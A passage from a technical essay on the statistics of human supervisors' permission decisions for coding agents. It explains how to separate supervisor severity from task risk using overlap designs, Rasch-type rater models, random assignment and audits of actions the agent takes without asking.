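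Repeated judgments by one supervisor can't replace a second supervisor. Suppose that 2 of the remainder's 3 points come from the interaction and 1 from inconsistency. If Ana rated every action many times, her inconsistency would average out, but her severity and her particular views would remain. Dependability would rise from 0.50 to at most 4 / (4 + 1 + 2) = 0.57, whereas adding one rating from a second supervisor would raise it to 0.67. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) found a similar limit when three people rated emojis produced by language models. Reliability could not reach 0.8 with three annotators, however many sentences they rated. Reaching 0.8 with the existing 290 items would have taken 27 annotators.

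Repeated judgments are still useful, because they separate inconsistency from the interaction. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared an AI judge with a benchmark's built-in scoring on 2,160 runs by AI agents. The two agreed on 49% to 68% of runs, depending on the kind of task and the model. When the judge assessed the runs a second time, it gave the same verdict 98% of the time, so inconsistency explains very little of the disagreement. In an audit of people, repeats should be far enough apart that supervisors don't remember their earlier answers.

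### What the components depend on

*ASSERT* (2026) notes that such an analysis depends on a declared universe of conditions, which here means the supervisors whose judgments would be acceptable substitutes for one another. Security engineers at one company might differ little, while all of its developers might differ a lot. Ana's severity is an error if the organisation wants a limit that any of its supervisors could have set, but not if her agent will only ever work for her and she is entitled to set its limits.

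The average over that universe is also not the true risk. If none of the supervisors knows that some packages run code during installation, they may all underestimate the risk of package installs. Their close agreement would make dependability look high.

The choice of actions also affects the result. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), five people rated an AI model's behaviour in each scenario, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.33 where the model clearly failed and 1.01 in borderline cases. An audit full of obviously safe and obviously dangerous actions will therefore show little disagreement and a large variance between actions. If the actions in the example were all borderline, so that their variance was 1 instead of 4, dependability with one supervisor would be 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20 even if the other components stayed the same. An audit should have roughly the mix of actions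 that the agent proposes in practice.

An audit also needs more than a handful of supervisors to measure how much severity varies. If the true variance in severity is 1 and the effects follow a normal distribution, an audit with four supervisors and 20 actions could easily estimate the variance as anywhere from 0 to about 3.4. With 20 supervisors, the range narrows to about 0.4 to 1.8. Adding actions barely helps, since the uncertainty comes mostly from which supervisors happened to take part.

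Permission decisions are harder to analyze than ratings from 0 to 10 because the random variance of a yes-or-no answer depends on the probability of a denial. If that probability is p, the variance is p(1 − p). For Ana, this variance is 0.25 for package installs and about 0.10 for documentation edits, although she is equally severe on both. Variance components calculated directly from approvals and denials therefore depend on how often people deny the actions in the set, so severity is easier to compare on the log-odds scale.

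### Evidence on how much people differ

Researchers seldom calculate such components for judgments of AI. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) observes that people rarely treat human evaluations of AI as measurements with systematic errors. The available estimates vary widely. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, differences between annotators accounted for 29% of the random variation, and the interaction between annotators and items for another 23%. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 people rated the quality of short patient descriptions. Differences in their baseline strictness accounted for only about 8% of the variation left after allowing for how the descriptions were produced. Neither task resembles approving an agent's actions, so an organisation can't use these figures for its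 own supervisors.

Studies of real decisions can measure severity without giving everyone the same cases. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared American federal judges with comparable caseloads. In 1986–87, before federal sentencing guidelines took effect, the expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences was about 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93 it was about 11%. These figures are much smaller than the insurer's 55%, but averaging over many cases smooths out the interaction and inconsistency that a noise score for individual cases includes. In the 0-to-10 example, two randomly chosen supervisors would differ by about 2.3 points on a typical action and by 1.1 points in their long-run averages.

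For agents specifically, *DelegationBench* comes closest to an audit of permission decisions. It suggests that people differ in what they react to as well as in how strict they are. In 12 pairs of scenarios, the action was the same but the user had requested it in only one of the two. Without the request, the share of actions allowed fell by 8 to 58 percentage points, depending on the annotator. A model's score also depended on which annotator it was compared with. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 matched annotator B's decisions on 53% of the scenarios and annotator C's on 78%. But the annotators were three students labelling invented scenarios, so the results can't show how widely working supervisors vary. They also judged each scenario only once, so some of the differences between them may come from inconsistency in each student's own judgments.

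People can disagree about permission even when the facts are clear. Yan had three annotators classify 120 software tools by what they do, such as sending a message or deleting something. Their agreement was 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. This is only loosely comparable to the 12 to 22 split over bank transactions, which came from different people doing a different task. Still, the comparison suggests that better descriptions of an action won't by themselves make supervisors agree on whether to allow it.

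In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI involved in their work, and placed the answers on a five-level scale from no AI involvement to full automation. The type of task, the developers' attitudes to it and traits such as risk tolerance explained 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Giving each developer their own baseline raised that to 49%. These baselines combine the developer's strictness with the risk of their work, because the developers were describing their own jobs. A developer who wants tight control may be strict or may work on something where mistakes are serious.

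The survey by Salerno and colleagues has the same limitation, and it relies on what practitioners say they would do. It does show where they are likely to disagree. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. But 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root access, which gives full control of a computer, and 61.7% said the same of access to sensitive data. For deleting files, 69.2% were less likely to give permission, but only 23.4% ruled it out. Requests for root access, sensitive data or file deletion would therefore reveal more about differences between supervisors than read-only requests, which nearly everyone would approve. An audit would have to specify the files and computers involved, since respondents could have had very different ones in mind.

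## Collecting decisions that can separate severity from risk

An audit takes supervisors away from their work to judge test cases. An organisation would rather use their ordinary permission decisions, which require no extra work and soon run into the thousands. Whether those decisions can separate severity from task risk depends less on their number than on which supervisors reviewed which actions.

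### Why one supervisor's record is never enough

In the running example, the log-odds of a denial are r + s. Choose any number c, add it to the risk of every task and subtract it from the supervisor's severity:

(r + c) + (s − c) = r + s

The sum is the same, so the predicted probabilities are too. Each row below describes a different supervisor reviewing different work, but every row gives Ana's denial rates of 12%, 50% and 88%.

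| Explanation | Severity s | Documentation edit r | Package install r | Schema change r | Sums r + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict supervisor | +1 | −3 | −1 | +1 | −2, 0, +2 |
| Average supervisor, riskier work | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 | −2, 0, +2 |
| Lenient supervisor, riskier work still | −1 | −1 | +1 | +3 | −2, 0, +2 |

Ten thousand more decisions by Ana would make the estimates of the three sums more precise, but would not help us tell which row is correct. Statisticians say that r and s are not *identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine their values.

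In every row, schema changes are 2 above package installs, which are 2 above documentation edits. So if the formula holds, Ana's decisions alone can show which actions are riskier and by how much. They can't show the absolute level of risk, and without it nobody can tell how much of her agent's learned limit comes from her strictness.

### Two supervisors with nothing in common

Hiring a second supervisor doesn't help if the two never review the same things. Suppose Ana reviews only package installs and Ben reviews only schema changes. Each denies 50%, so the two kinds of action look equally risky and the two supervisors look equally strict. Very different explanations fit just as well:

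| Explanation | Ana's s | Installs r | Ben's s | Schema changes r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| No differences at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reverse | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

*Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (Linacre, 2013) gives a similar example with a test. Two people answer questions 1 and 2, another two answer questions 3 and 4, and each person gets one right. The second pair is more able if questions 3 and 4 were harder, but we can't tell from the scores whether they were. Psychometricians call such a design *disconnected*. It splits into subsets, and only values within the same subset can be compared.

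Software can hide the problem. Facets, a program that fits the many-facet Rasch model, prints a value for everyone even when the data form disconnected subsets. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, from the program's manual, explains that all the values in one subset can move up or down together without affecting how well the model fits. In the manual's example, the data support the 2.34 log-odds difference between two students in one subset, but not the printed difference of 0.54 between one of them and a student in another subset.

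Coding agents easily produce disconnected records. For example, Shukla and colleagues designed Hedwig to store its learned weights separately for each code repository. If every developer in a company had their own repository, each developer's decisions would form a separate subset.

An analyst who discovers this after collecting the decisions has to add an assumption. Winsteps suggests assuming either that the tasks are alike or that the people are, and trying both. For Ana and Ben, both assumptions lead to the middle row of the table, which is wrong about both the supervisors and the work. Getting the same result from both assumptions is therefore no evidence that either is right.

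### What shared actions make possible

Now suppose that Ana and Ben independently judge the same action. They can disagree in two ways: only Ana denies it, or only Ben does. With p for each person's probability of denial, the ratio of the two chances is:

[p(Ana) × (1 − p(Ben))] / [(1 − p(Ana)) × p(Ben)] = e^(r + 1) / e^(r − 1) = e² ≈ 7.4

The task risk r cancels out, so whichever actions the two share, cases in which only Ana denies should outnumber cases in which only Ben denies by about 7.4 to 1. An analyst can estimate the difference in severity by counting both kinds of disagreement and taking the natural logarithm of the ratio. The difference also makes their separate records comparable. If Ana denies half the installs, Ben denies half the schema changes and Ana is stricter by 2, schema changes must be riskier by 2.

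The method needs disagreements in both directions. If Ana denies 20 actions that Ben allows, and Ben denies none that Ana allows, Ana is evidently stricter, but the method can't estimate how much stricter because the ratio of 20 to 0 has no finite logarithm. Linacre calls this a *Guttman split*. He analysed a set of Olympic skating scores for ten years before noticing that it contained one. The top five performances had received only 58s and 59s out of 60, and no other performance had scored above 58. He could tell from the scores that the top five were better than the rest, but not by how much.

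A design is *connected* when shared actions link every supervisor to every other, directly or through colleagues. If Ana shares actions with Ben, and Ben shares others with a third supervisor, Ana and the third supervisor are comparable too. A few well-placed decisions can create these links. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes describes a panel of 18 essay raters, one of whom also marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' workloads. Without that person, the panel would have split into three unconnected subsets of seven, eight and two raters.

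Connection can also disappear when an analyst uses only part of the data. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency* analysed 142,030 marks from a clinical examination for British physicians, and the full set was connected. Three selections of the data, each covering three exam rounds, were also connected, but one covering two rounds split into 19 disconnected subsets. Even if a company's record for a year is connected, its record for a single month may not be.

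### Double review and anchor actions

One way to create overlap is to send a random sample of real actions to two supervisors. The sample reflects the agent's actual work, but reviewing it takes a second person's time. As in a noise audit, both supervisors must see the same information and judge independently. The study plan should also specify whose answer binds the agent, because letting either supervisor veto an action would restrict the agent more during the study.

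Anchor actions are fixed test actions that every supervisor judges. They have to be written and kept realistic, and supervisors may answer differently if they recognise a test or know that the action won't run. But a small set can link many supervisors. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, found that when most cases get only one rating, the best way to link raters is to have them all rate the same set. Reviewing every case twice gave more precise estimates but took much more work.

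The choice of anchors matters as well as their number. Myford (2000), in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, had all raters in a session of the Test of Spoken English score six benchmark recordings. Every set of benchmarks she tried, however small, provided at least the minimum connection between raters. The links were most stable with recordings of the highest-scoring speakers and least stable with recordings of the lowest-scoring speakers.

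For yes-or-no decisions, the most useful anchors are the ones supervisors are likely to disagree on. If Ana and Ben both judge 100 package installs, Ana should be the only one to deny about 44 times and Ben about 6 times. The estimated difference in severity would then usually fall between 1.1 and 2.9. With only 25 shared installs, there is about a one-in-five chance that Ben is never the only one to deny, which leaves no finite estimate. The chance is also about one in five with 100 shared documentation edits, because both supervisors approve nearly all of them.

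### How much overlap is enough

No single number of shared raters and tasks is right for every case. In simulated exams where every rater marks everything, one of each can be enough to put two small exams on the same scale. With 1,000 examinees and 90% of the possible ratings missing, it takes about 12 in total. Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*, recommend a large shared set that covers the full range of scores. They also found that scores from automated systems do not connect human raters adequately, so a company shouldn't rely on an AI reviewer as the only link between its supervisors.

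For ratings of AI output, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five annotators per item as an example, but warn that this isn't enough if separate groups of annotators never rate the same items. How much overlap an organisation needs also depends on what it wants to estimate. In the simulations in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* (Wind and Jones, 2018), using a small shared set affected estimates of rater severity more than estimates for examinees or tasks. A shared set that is large enough to rank actions by risk may therefore be too small to compare Ana's severity with Ben's.

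Correcting for severity can make the results less accurate when there is very little overlap. If two supervisors really differ by 0.5 but the estimate of that difference is typically off by 0.9, the correction adds more error than it removes.

Two people's severity can sometimes be compared even if they never judge the same action. In Linacre's *Judging Plans and Facets* (1997), 32 people write three essays each, and having 12 judges mark all 96 essays would take 1,152 ratings. A minimal plan needs only 96 ratings, one per essay, with each writer's essays going to three different judges. The shared writers make it possible to compare the judges, but with low precision. Similarly, Ana and Ben could each review some package installs and some schema changes, with no action reviewed by both. This assumes that the installs Ana sees are as risky as the ones Ben sees, which may be false if they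 work on different projects.

### Letting chance decide who reviews what

Random assignment makes that assumption safer. Economists use it to study officials who differ in leniency, such as judges. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, start with a simple case in which a coin flip sends each patent application to one of two examiners. Neither examiner gets better applications on average, so a lasting gap in their approval rates must come from the examiners themselves. If coin flips divided an equal mix of the three kinds of action between Ana and Ben, Ana would deny about 50% of hers and Ben about 21% of his. With 100 actions each, chance could easily shift that gap of 29 percentage points by 13 points in either direction.

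No action needs a second review, but supervisors have to rule on projects they may not know well. The assignment must also stay random. If an agent can resubmit a refused action and reach a different supervisor, or if developers wait for Ben's shift before starting risky work, the two supervisors no longer receive the same mix of actions.

Sometimes assignment is random only within groups. The US Patent Office first sorts applications by technology, then assigns each one effectively at random to a specialist working in that field at the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore compare each examiner's approval rate with the average for that examiner's group. Likewise, if a company sends database requests to one team and security requests to another, it can compare supervisors within each team but not between teams.

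Two supervisors with different denial rates may also disagree about which actions are riskier. Many studies of leniency assume that all examiners rank cases in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since patent examiners may weigh novelty and usefulness differently, and less skilled ones make mistakes. They cite a finding that differences in skill account for about 40% of the variation in radiologists' leniency. Two patent examiners never judge the same application, so nobody can check their rankings directly. Judges on panels do hear the same cases, and their rankings often conflict, though not enough to distort the results of leniency studies much. It is therefore worthwhile to have two supervisors review some of the same actions, even where assignment is random, because this shows whether they disagree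 about which actions are riskier as well as where to draw the line.

When supervisors share no actions, analysts can use *group anchoring*, which sets the averages of separate groups equal. Random assignment is a good justification for this. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested the method with simulations and with 13 raters' scores for 75 musical performances. Group anchoring estimated the students' results about as well as designs with partial overlap did. Its estimates of rater severity were less stable, so it is a poor substitute for shared actions when an organisation mainly wants to know how strict its supervisors are.

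### Why a lenient team looks normal

All these comparisons yield *relative severity*, meaning how strict each supervisor is compared with the others. Even with perfect overlap, an analyst can add a constant c to every task risk and subtract it from every supervisor's severity without changing any prediction. Analysts usually resolve this by setting the average severity to zero, as is already the case for Ana and Ben at +1 and −1.

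Suppose Ana leaves and two people as lenient as Ben join him. All three now get a severity of 0, and the estimated risks of the three kinds of action fall from −3, −1 and +1 to −4, −2 and 0. The supervisors agree with one another about as much as the model predicts, and nothing in their decisions shows that the team is lenient.

Measuring *absolute severity* means comparing supervisors with a standard outside their own decisions, such as how often the actions they allow cause harm. Organisations often have relevant records, including incidents and rollbacks (changes that someone had to undo). If 8% of the schema changes that Ben's team approves are rolled back, the company can ask whether that is too many without knowing how other teams decide.

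Simply comparing incident rates can mislead, because a lenient supervisor who mostly sees safe actions will have few incidents. Economists look instead at the cases that a decision-maker only just approved. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) applied this idea to defendants awaiting trial in Chile. To be released, immigrants needed a probability of misconduct 5 to 7.2 percentage points lower than Chileans did. For a supervisor, the equivalent would be the incident rate among the riskiest actions they approve.

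Outcome data also has a gap, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A defendant who stays in jail cannot miss the trial, so the judge's decision hides the outcome that a risk assessment should predict. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the visible outcomes estimates P(harm | case, released) instead of P(harm | case). If Ana approves schema changes only with a tested backup, the low rollback rate of the approved changes applies to changes with tested backups, not to schema changes in general.

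Random assignment to several supervisors narrows this gap. Suppose Ben approves 50 of every 100 schema changes sent to him, and 4 of those 50 end in a rollback. If all 50 refused changes were harmless, the rollback rate for the full 100 would be 4%, and if all 50 were harmful, it would be 54%. Ana approves 12 of her 100 and 1 ends in a rollback, so her range is 1% to 89%. Both receive the same mix of changes, so apart from chance variation the true rate must lie in both ranges. Ben's range is narrower because he approves more changes. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) addresses the same problem for defendants in New York City, using differences between judges to study what would happen if all defendants went free.

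Assignment can't help with actions that every supervisor refuses. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that fills in a bad outcome wherever decision-makers consistently reject a case. This method assumes the decision-makers are right, so it cannot show that a whole team is too strict. Running the refused actions on a disposable copy of the database would be a better test. Outcomes can also expose dangers that every supervisor misses, but only if the harm is visible and common enough. After 300 installs without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as 1%.

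### Filling the gap when the agent stops asking

A learned limit keeps some decisions out of the record. When an action in Hedwig goes ahead silently, the developer gives no answer, so the regression has no data on whether they would have approved it.

The missing decisions distort simple comparisons between supervisors. Under the earlier 15% rule, Ana's agent stops asking about documentation edits, and Ben's stops asking about edits and installs. If the three kinds of action are equally common, Ana's recorded denial rate rises from 50% to 69% and Ben's from 21% to 50%, although neither has become stricter. Schema changes are also the only kind that both supervisors still review. If Ben's agent learned to make those without asking, Ana and Ben would no longer review any of the same kinds of action.

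When the agent acts without asking, it should record the supervisor's decision as missing, not as an approval. Otherwise, every action it takes alone would count as evidence that it was right not to ask.

*Random audits* can replace some of the missing decisions. The agent picks a small, known fraction of the actions it would take without asking and submits them for review. If Ben's agent would make 1,000 installs without asking and submits 5% of them, Ben reviews 50. Each represents 20 installs, so if he refuses 6, he would probably have refused about 120 of the 1,000. The selection must be random because, if the agent submitted only the installs it was least sure of, Ben's decisions would be little help in estimating how many of the others he would refuse.

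Fifty audits are enough to catch a large mistake, but not to tell whether a denial rate near the 15% threshold is above or below it. Six denials out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 24%. With 60 denials out of 500, the range would be about 9% to 15%.

Ideally, an audit request should arrive before the action runs and look like any other request. A supervisor who reviews an install afterwards may already know that it worked, and one who knows the request is an audit may be unusually careful. Reviewing afterwards avoids delays, but it can't prevent harm, and judging a finished action is different from deciding whether to permit it. If the company sends some audited actions to both Ana and Ben, those requests also restore the overlap between the actions they review.

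## Estimating severity and task risk together

Once supervisors have judged enough of the same actions, a rater model can estimate everyone's severity and every task risk from one set of decisions. The many-facet Rasch model does this by applying the sum r + s to every combination of action and supervisor:

ln( P_ij / (1 − P_ij) ) = r_i + s_j

P_ij is the probability that supervisor j denies an action of kind i, r_i is the risk of that kind of action, and s_j is the supervisor's severity. A *facet* is anything in the situation that systematically affects the judgments. This model has two facets, actions and supervisors. An analyst could include a third, such as whether the agent is working on a live system or a test copy, by adding a term to the sum.

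The model is close to ordinary regression. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* (2009) describes the basic Rasch model as a logistic regression with a coefficient for each person and each test item. *Hierarchical Generalized Linear Models for the Analysis of Judge Ratings* (Muckle and Karabatsos, 2009) shows that the many-facet version is a special case of a two-level generalized linear model, which many statistics packages can fit. Hedwig's designers could add a severity term by giving its regression an extra input for each developer and fitting it to several developers' decisions at once.

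### Answers with more than two levels

Some systems offer more choices than approve and deny. Suppose a supervisor can let the agent take an action unasked from now on (answer 0), have it ask each time (answer 1) or forbid the action (answer 2). The model then compares each answer with the one below it:

ln( P_ijk / P_ij(k−1) ) = r_i + s_j − τ_k

P_ijk is the probability that supervisor j gives answer k to an action of kind i. The *threshold* τ_k is the value of r + s at which answers k and k − 1 are equally likely. With thresholds of −1 and +1, Ana and Ben would answer as follows for package installs:

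| Supervisor | r + s | Act unasked | Ask each time | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Ben | −2 | 72% | 27% | 1% |

For Ana, the log-odds of "ask" against "act unasked" are 0 − (−1) = 1, so she is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely to choose "ask" as "act unasked". The log-odds of "forbid" against "ask" are 0 − 1 = −1, so she is also about 2.7 times as likely to choose "ask" as "forbid".

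The simplest version of the model uses the same thresholds for every supervisor. Another version gives each supervisor their own thresholds, τ_jk. This allows for people who use the answer options differently, but it requires estimating more values.

Versions designed for marking subtract severity, so if an analyst codes denials as 1 and uses software set up for marks, it will list Ana as the lenient supervisor.

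### Working out the difference by hand

Suppose Ana and Ben independently review the same 200 package installs:

| | Ben denies | Ben approves |
|---|---|---|
| Ana denies | 12 | 88 |
| Ana approves | 12 | 88 |

Ana alone denies in 88 cases, and Ben alone denies in 12. The estimated difference in severity is ln(88/12) = 1.99, close to the true value of 2. Its standard error is √(1/88 + 1/12) = 0.31, which gives a 95% range of about 1.4 to 2.6. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller count, so more cases in which only Ben denies would narrow the range most.

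The calculation ignores the 100 installs on which the supervisors agree, because matching decisions don't show who is stricter. When exactly one supervisor denies an install, Ana's share of those denials depends only on the difference in severity, because task risk cancels out. *The disappearing beta trick* (2014) uses the same algebra to compare two test questions, counting only the people who got exactly one of them right so that the people's ability drops out. The agreements are still useful for estimating task risk, because an action that both supervisors deny is probably riskier than one that both approve.

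The cancellation matters most when the actions vary in risk. Suppose half the shared actions were documentation edits and half were schema changes. Ana would deny 50% of them overall and Ben 26%, a log-odds difference of only 1.05. Comparing overall denial rates would understate the difference in severity by almost half. The disagreements would still split 7.4 to 1, and the natural log of that ratio is the correct difference, 2.

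With severities centred on zero, Ana's severity is +1.0 and Ben's is −1.0. We can then calculate the risk of the installs from either person's record. Ana denied 100 of 200, a log-odds of 0, so the risk is 0 − 1.0 = −1.0. Ben denied 24 of 200, a log-odds of −1.99, so the risk is −1.99 + 1.0 = −0.99.

*Doing the Arithmetic Redux* (2014) extends the method to more than two people by putting the log-ratio for every pair into a table and averaging each row. Suppose the log-ratios are 2.0 for Ana against Ben, 1.1 for Ana against a third supervisor, and 1.0 for the third supervisor against Ben. Each row also includes a zero for the person against themselves, so Ana's severity is (0 + 2.0 + 1.1)/3 = 1.03, Ben's is −1.00 and the third supervisor's is −0.03. The method fails if any pair disagrees in only one direction.

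Software handles such gaps better because it uses all the decisions together. It adjusts the estimates until the number of denials the model expects from each supervisor, and for each kind of action, equals the number observed. According to Winsteps, the software needs only the decisions supervisors made, so no one has to fill in decisions for actions a supervisor never saw.

The usual procedure, joint maximum likelihood, estimates all the risks and severities at once. If the analyst gave each of the 200 installs its own risk, it would estimate the difference in severity as 3.98, twice the right answer. For an install with one denial, it would set the risk midway between the two supervisors' severities. Ana's log-odds of denying would then be only half the difference in severity, so the difference would have to double to match the 88 to 12 split. Giving all the installs a shared risk avoids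 this error, as does the hand calculation.

### Checking whether the model fits

The estimates are only as good as the assumption that risk and severity add up. A *residual* measures how surprising one decision is under that assumption:

z = (x − P) / √(P(1 − P))

Here x is 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval, and P is the predicted probability of a denial. When Ana approves a schema change, P is 0.88 and z is −2.7. When Ben denies a documentation edit, P is 0.018 and z is +7.4.

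Analysts of essay marks commonly treat a residual beyond ±2 as significantly unexpected, and Thomas Eckes, in his chapter for the Council of Europe, considers the fit satisfactory if no more than about 5% of residuals are that large. This rule works poorly for yes-or-no decisions because, even if Ana follows the model exactly, about 8% of her decisions will have residuals beyond ±2 when she reviews equal numbers of the three kinds of action. It is better to compare the number of large residuals with the number the model predicts.

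*Fit statistics* summarise one supervisor's residuals:

outfit = average of z²

infit = sum of (x − P)² / sum of P(1 − P)

Both should be close to 1. A value above 1 means the supervisor is more erratic than the model predicts, and a value below 1 means they are less erratic. A common rule is to accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, but some researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3.

Suppose Ben reviews 100 actions of each kind and follows the model closely, except that he refuses five documentation edits when it predicts about two. Each of those refusals has a squared residual of 55, which raises his outfit to 1.58. His infit is only 1.08 because it gives little weight to actions whose outcome was almost certain. Outfit is therefore good at flagging a few strange decisions, but someone has to read the five edits to find out whether Ben was careless or had noticed something wrong with them.

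Very low values can be a warning too. Eckes notes that they can appear when two insecure markers consult each other, or when one copies the other to avoid a penalty for disagreeing. Supervisors who discuss an action before answering would also look more predictable than they are, and their decisions would no longer be independent.

*Separation reliability* is the share of the variation in estimated severity that is not due to measurement error:

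separation reliability = (variance of the estimates − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimates

If the severity estimates for a team of supervisors have a variance of 1.2 and standard errors of 0.4, separation reliability is (1.2 − 0.16)/1.2 = 0.87. With standard errors of 1.0 it would be 0.17, and most of the apparent differences between supervisors would be noise. A high value means that the supervisors differ in severity, although the word "reliability" could suggest that they agree. Among the 18 essay markers in the Council of Europe chapter it was 0.98, even though all of them had been trained.

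Like other comparisons among colleagues, these checks miss faults that the whole team shares. The two most severe essay markers on the panel had a weighted kappa of 0.67, tied for the highest agreement among the 14 pairs that Eckes compared.

### What a correction can change

Those two markers gave one examinee an average mark of 4.33, which rounds to level 4. Eckes estimated that markers of average severity would have given 4.84, which rounds to level 5, the highest. Correcting for severity changed the level of 53 of the 307 examinees (17.3%), even though the corrected and uncorrected averages had a correlation of 0.96.

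Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to a public OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models trained in different ways, along with human writers and a program that copied an article's first three sentences.

T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both of them and above the human-written summaries. Many of the ratings for one of these two models came from severe raters, including one who strongly favoured the middle of the scale.

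We can be more confident that the old ranking was misleading than that the new one is right. Only 371 combinations of summary and source had ratings from two or more people, and many summaries had just one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include the source of the summary as a facet, but the data could not support that model, so they fitted a separate one for each source. Each fit has its own zero point, and ranking the sources against one another assumes that those zero points are equivalent. If one source happened to get only strict raters, a model fitted to that source alone could not detect it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The study shows that allowing for differences between raters can change the ranking of AI models, but it does not establish which summaries were best.

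In the same way, a company that ranked its agents by their denial rates would underrate one that worked mainly for Ana.

### Allowing for inconsistent supervisors

The many-facet Rasch model assumes that all supervisors respond equally sharply to differences in risk. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, drop this assumption. For yes-or-no decisions, the part of their model that concerns consistency amounts to:

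ln( P_ij / (1 − P_ij) ) = a_j (r_i + s_j)

The new term a_j is the supervisor's consistency. It shows how much their answers depend on the risk of the action:

| Consistency of a supervisor with s = +1 | Documentation edit | Package install | Schema change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| a = 1 (Ana) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| a = 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |

If the mix is equal, all three supervisors deny half of the actions, but an agent can learn much more about risk from the third. In the full model, each rater also has their own thresholds, and some tasks distinguish between examinees better than others.

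Uto and Ueno tested the new model on simulated marks from ten raters. When they replaced half of the marks from six of the raters with random ones, the typical error in the examinees' estimated ability was 0.18 with the new model and 0.26 with a many-facet Rasch model that had separate thresholds for each rater. They also asked real people to mark essays badly in specific ways. The model correctly identified the raters who had been told to be strict or lenient, but three people told to spend no more than 15 seconds on each essay were not particularly inconsistent. A supervisor who decides quickly is therefore not necessarily deciding at random.

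Uto and Ueno note that the extra terms improve accuracy only when the better fit outweighs the added error from having less data for each estimate. In simulations where five raters gave 90 marks each, the typical error was 0.09 for severity but 0.39 for consistency. With 500 marks each, the errors were 0.08 and 0.13. Task risk also no longer cancels out when two supervisors differ in consistency, so the hand calculation no longer works.

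### Separating the right answer from the reported one

Another family of models assumes that each case has a single best answer, which raters report with varying accuracy. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, call this the ideal rating. Nobody observes it, so the model infers it from the ratings people give. In the first stage, the examinee's ability and the difficulty of the question determine the ideal rating. In the second, each rater turns the ideal rating into an actual one, with these probabilities:

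P(rating k | ideal rating ξ) is proportional to exp( −(k − ξ − φ)² / (2ψ²) )

The rater's bias φ is how far their ratings typically fall from the ideal rating, and the variability ψ is how much their ratings scatter. When the ratings are marks, a negative φ means the rater is severe. This sign convention differs even from those of other models of quality.

Patz and colleagues applied the model to a mathematics test in Florida, using 557 students' answers to 11 questions. In one part of the data, most raters had a variability below 0.45, but one had a variability of 0.72. A supervisor who varied that much would need clearer instructions or more time, and correcting for severity alone would not help.

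However, the ideal rating is really a consensus. When Patz and colleagues analyzed only raters working under the same scoring arrangement, one rater looked almost perfectly reliable, with an estimated variability of 0.05. The estimate rose to 0.37 when they added ratings of the same answers from raters working under two other arrangements. A supervisor can similarly look reliable just because the comparison includes only like-minded colleagues.

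Signal detection models replace the second stage with a more direct description of how the supervisor decides. The supervisor judges how dangerous an action seems and denies it if that impression exceeds a personal *criterion*. For yes-or-no decisions about actions that are either safe or dangerous, the log-odds of a denial are −c for a safe action and d − c for a dangerous one. The criterion c measures leniency, and the *detection* d measures how well the supervisor can tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

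Suppose, for illustration, that all package installs were safe and all schema changes dangerous:

| Supervisor | Detection d | Criterion c | Denies safe actions | Denies dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 12% | 50% |
| A more discerning colleague | 4 | 2 | 12% | 88% |

Ana catches more dangerous actions than Ben only because she refuses more actions of every kind. The colleague catches as many as Ana while refusing no more safe actions than Ben. An organisation can't see this difference from a single severity score, but would want to know about it before deciding whose judgment an agent should learn from.

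DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, built this kind of decision into the hierarchical model and applied it to several educational tests. DeCarlo and Zhou (2020), in *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring*, then allowed for raters who distinguish some neighbouring categories better than others. A supervisor might easily tell harmless actions from doubtful ones but struggle to tell doubtful from dangerous. With only two categories and a separate error rate for each, these models come close to the Dawid-Skene model, a standard tool for finding what kinds of mistake a judge makes.

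### Ten opinions about one install

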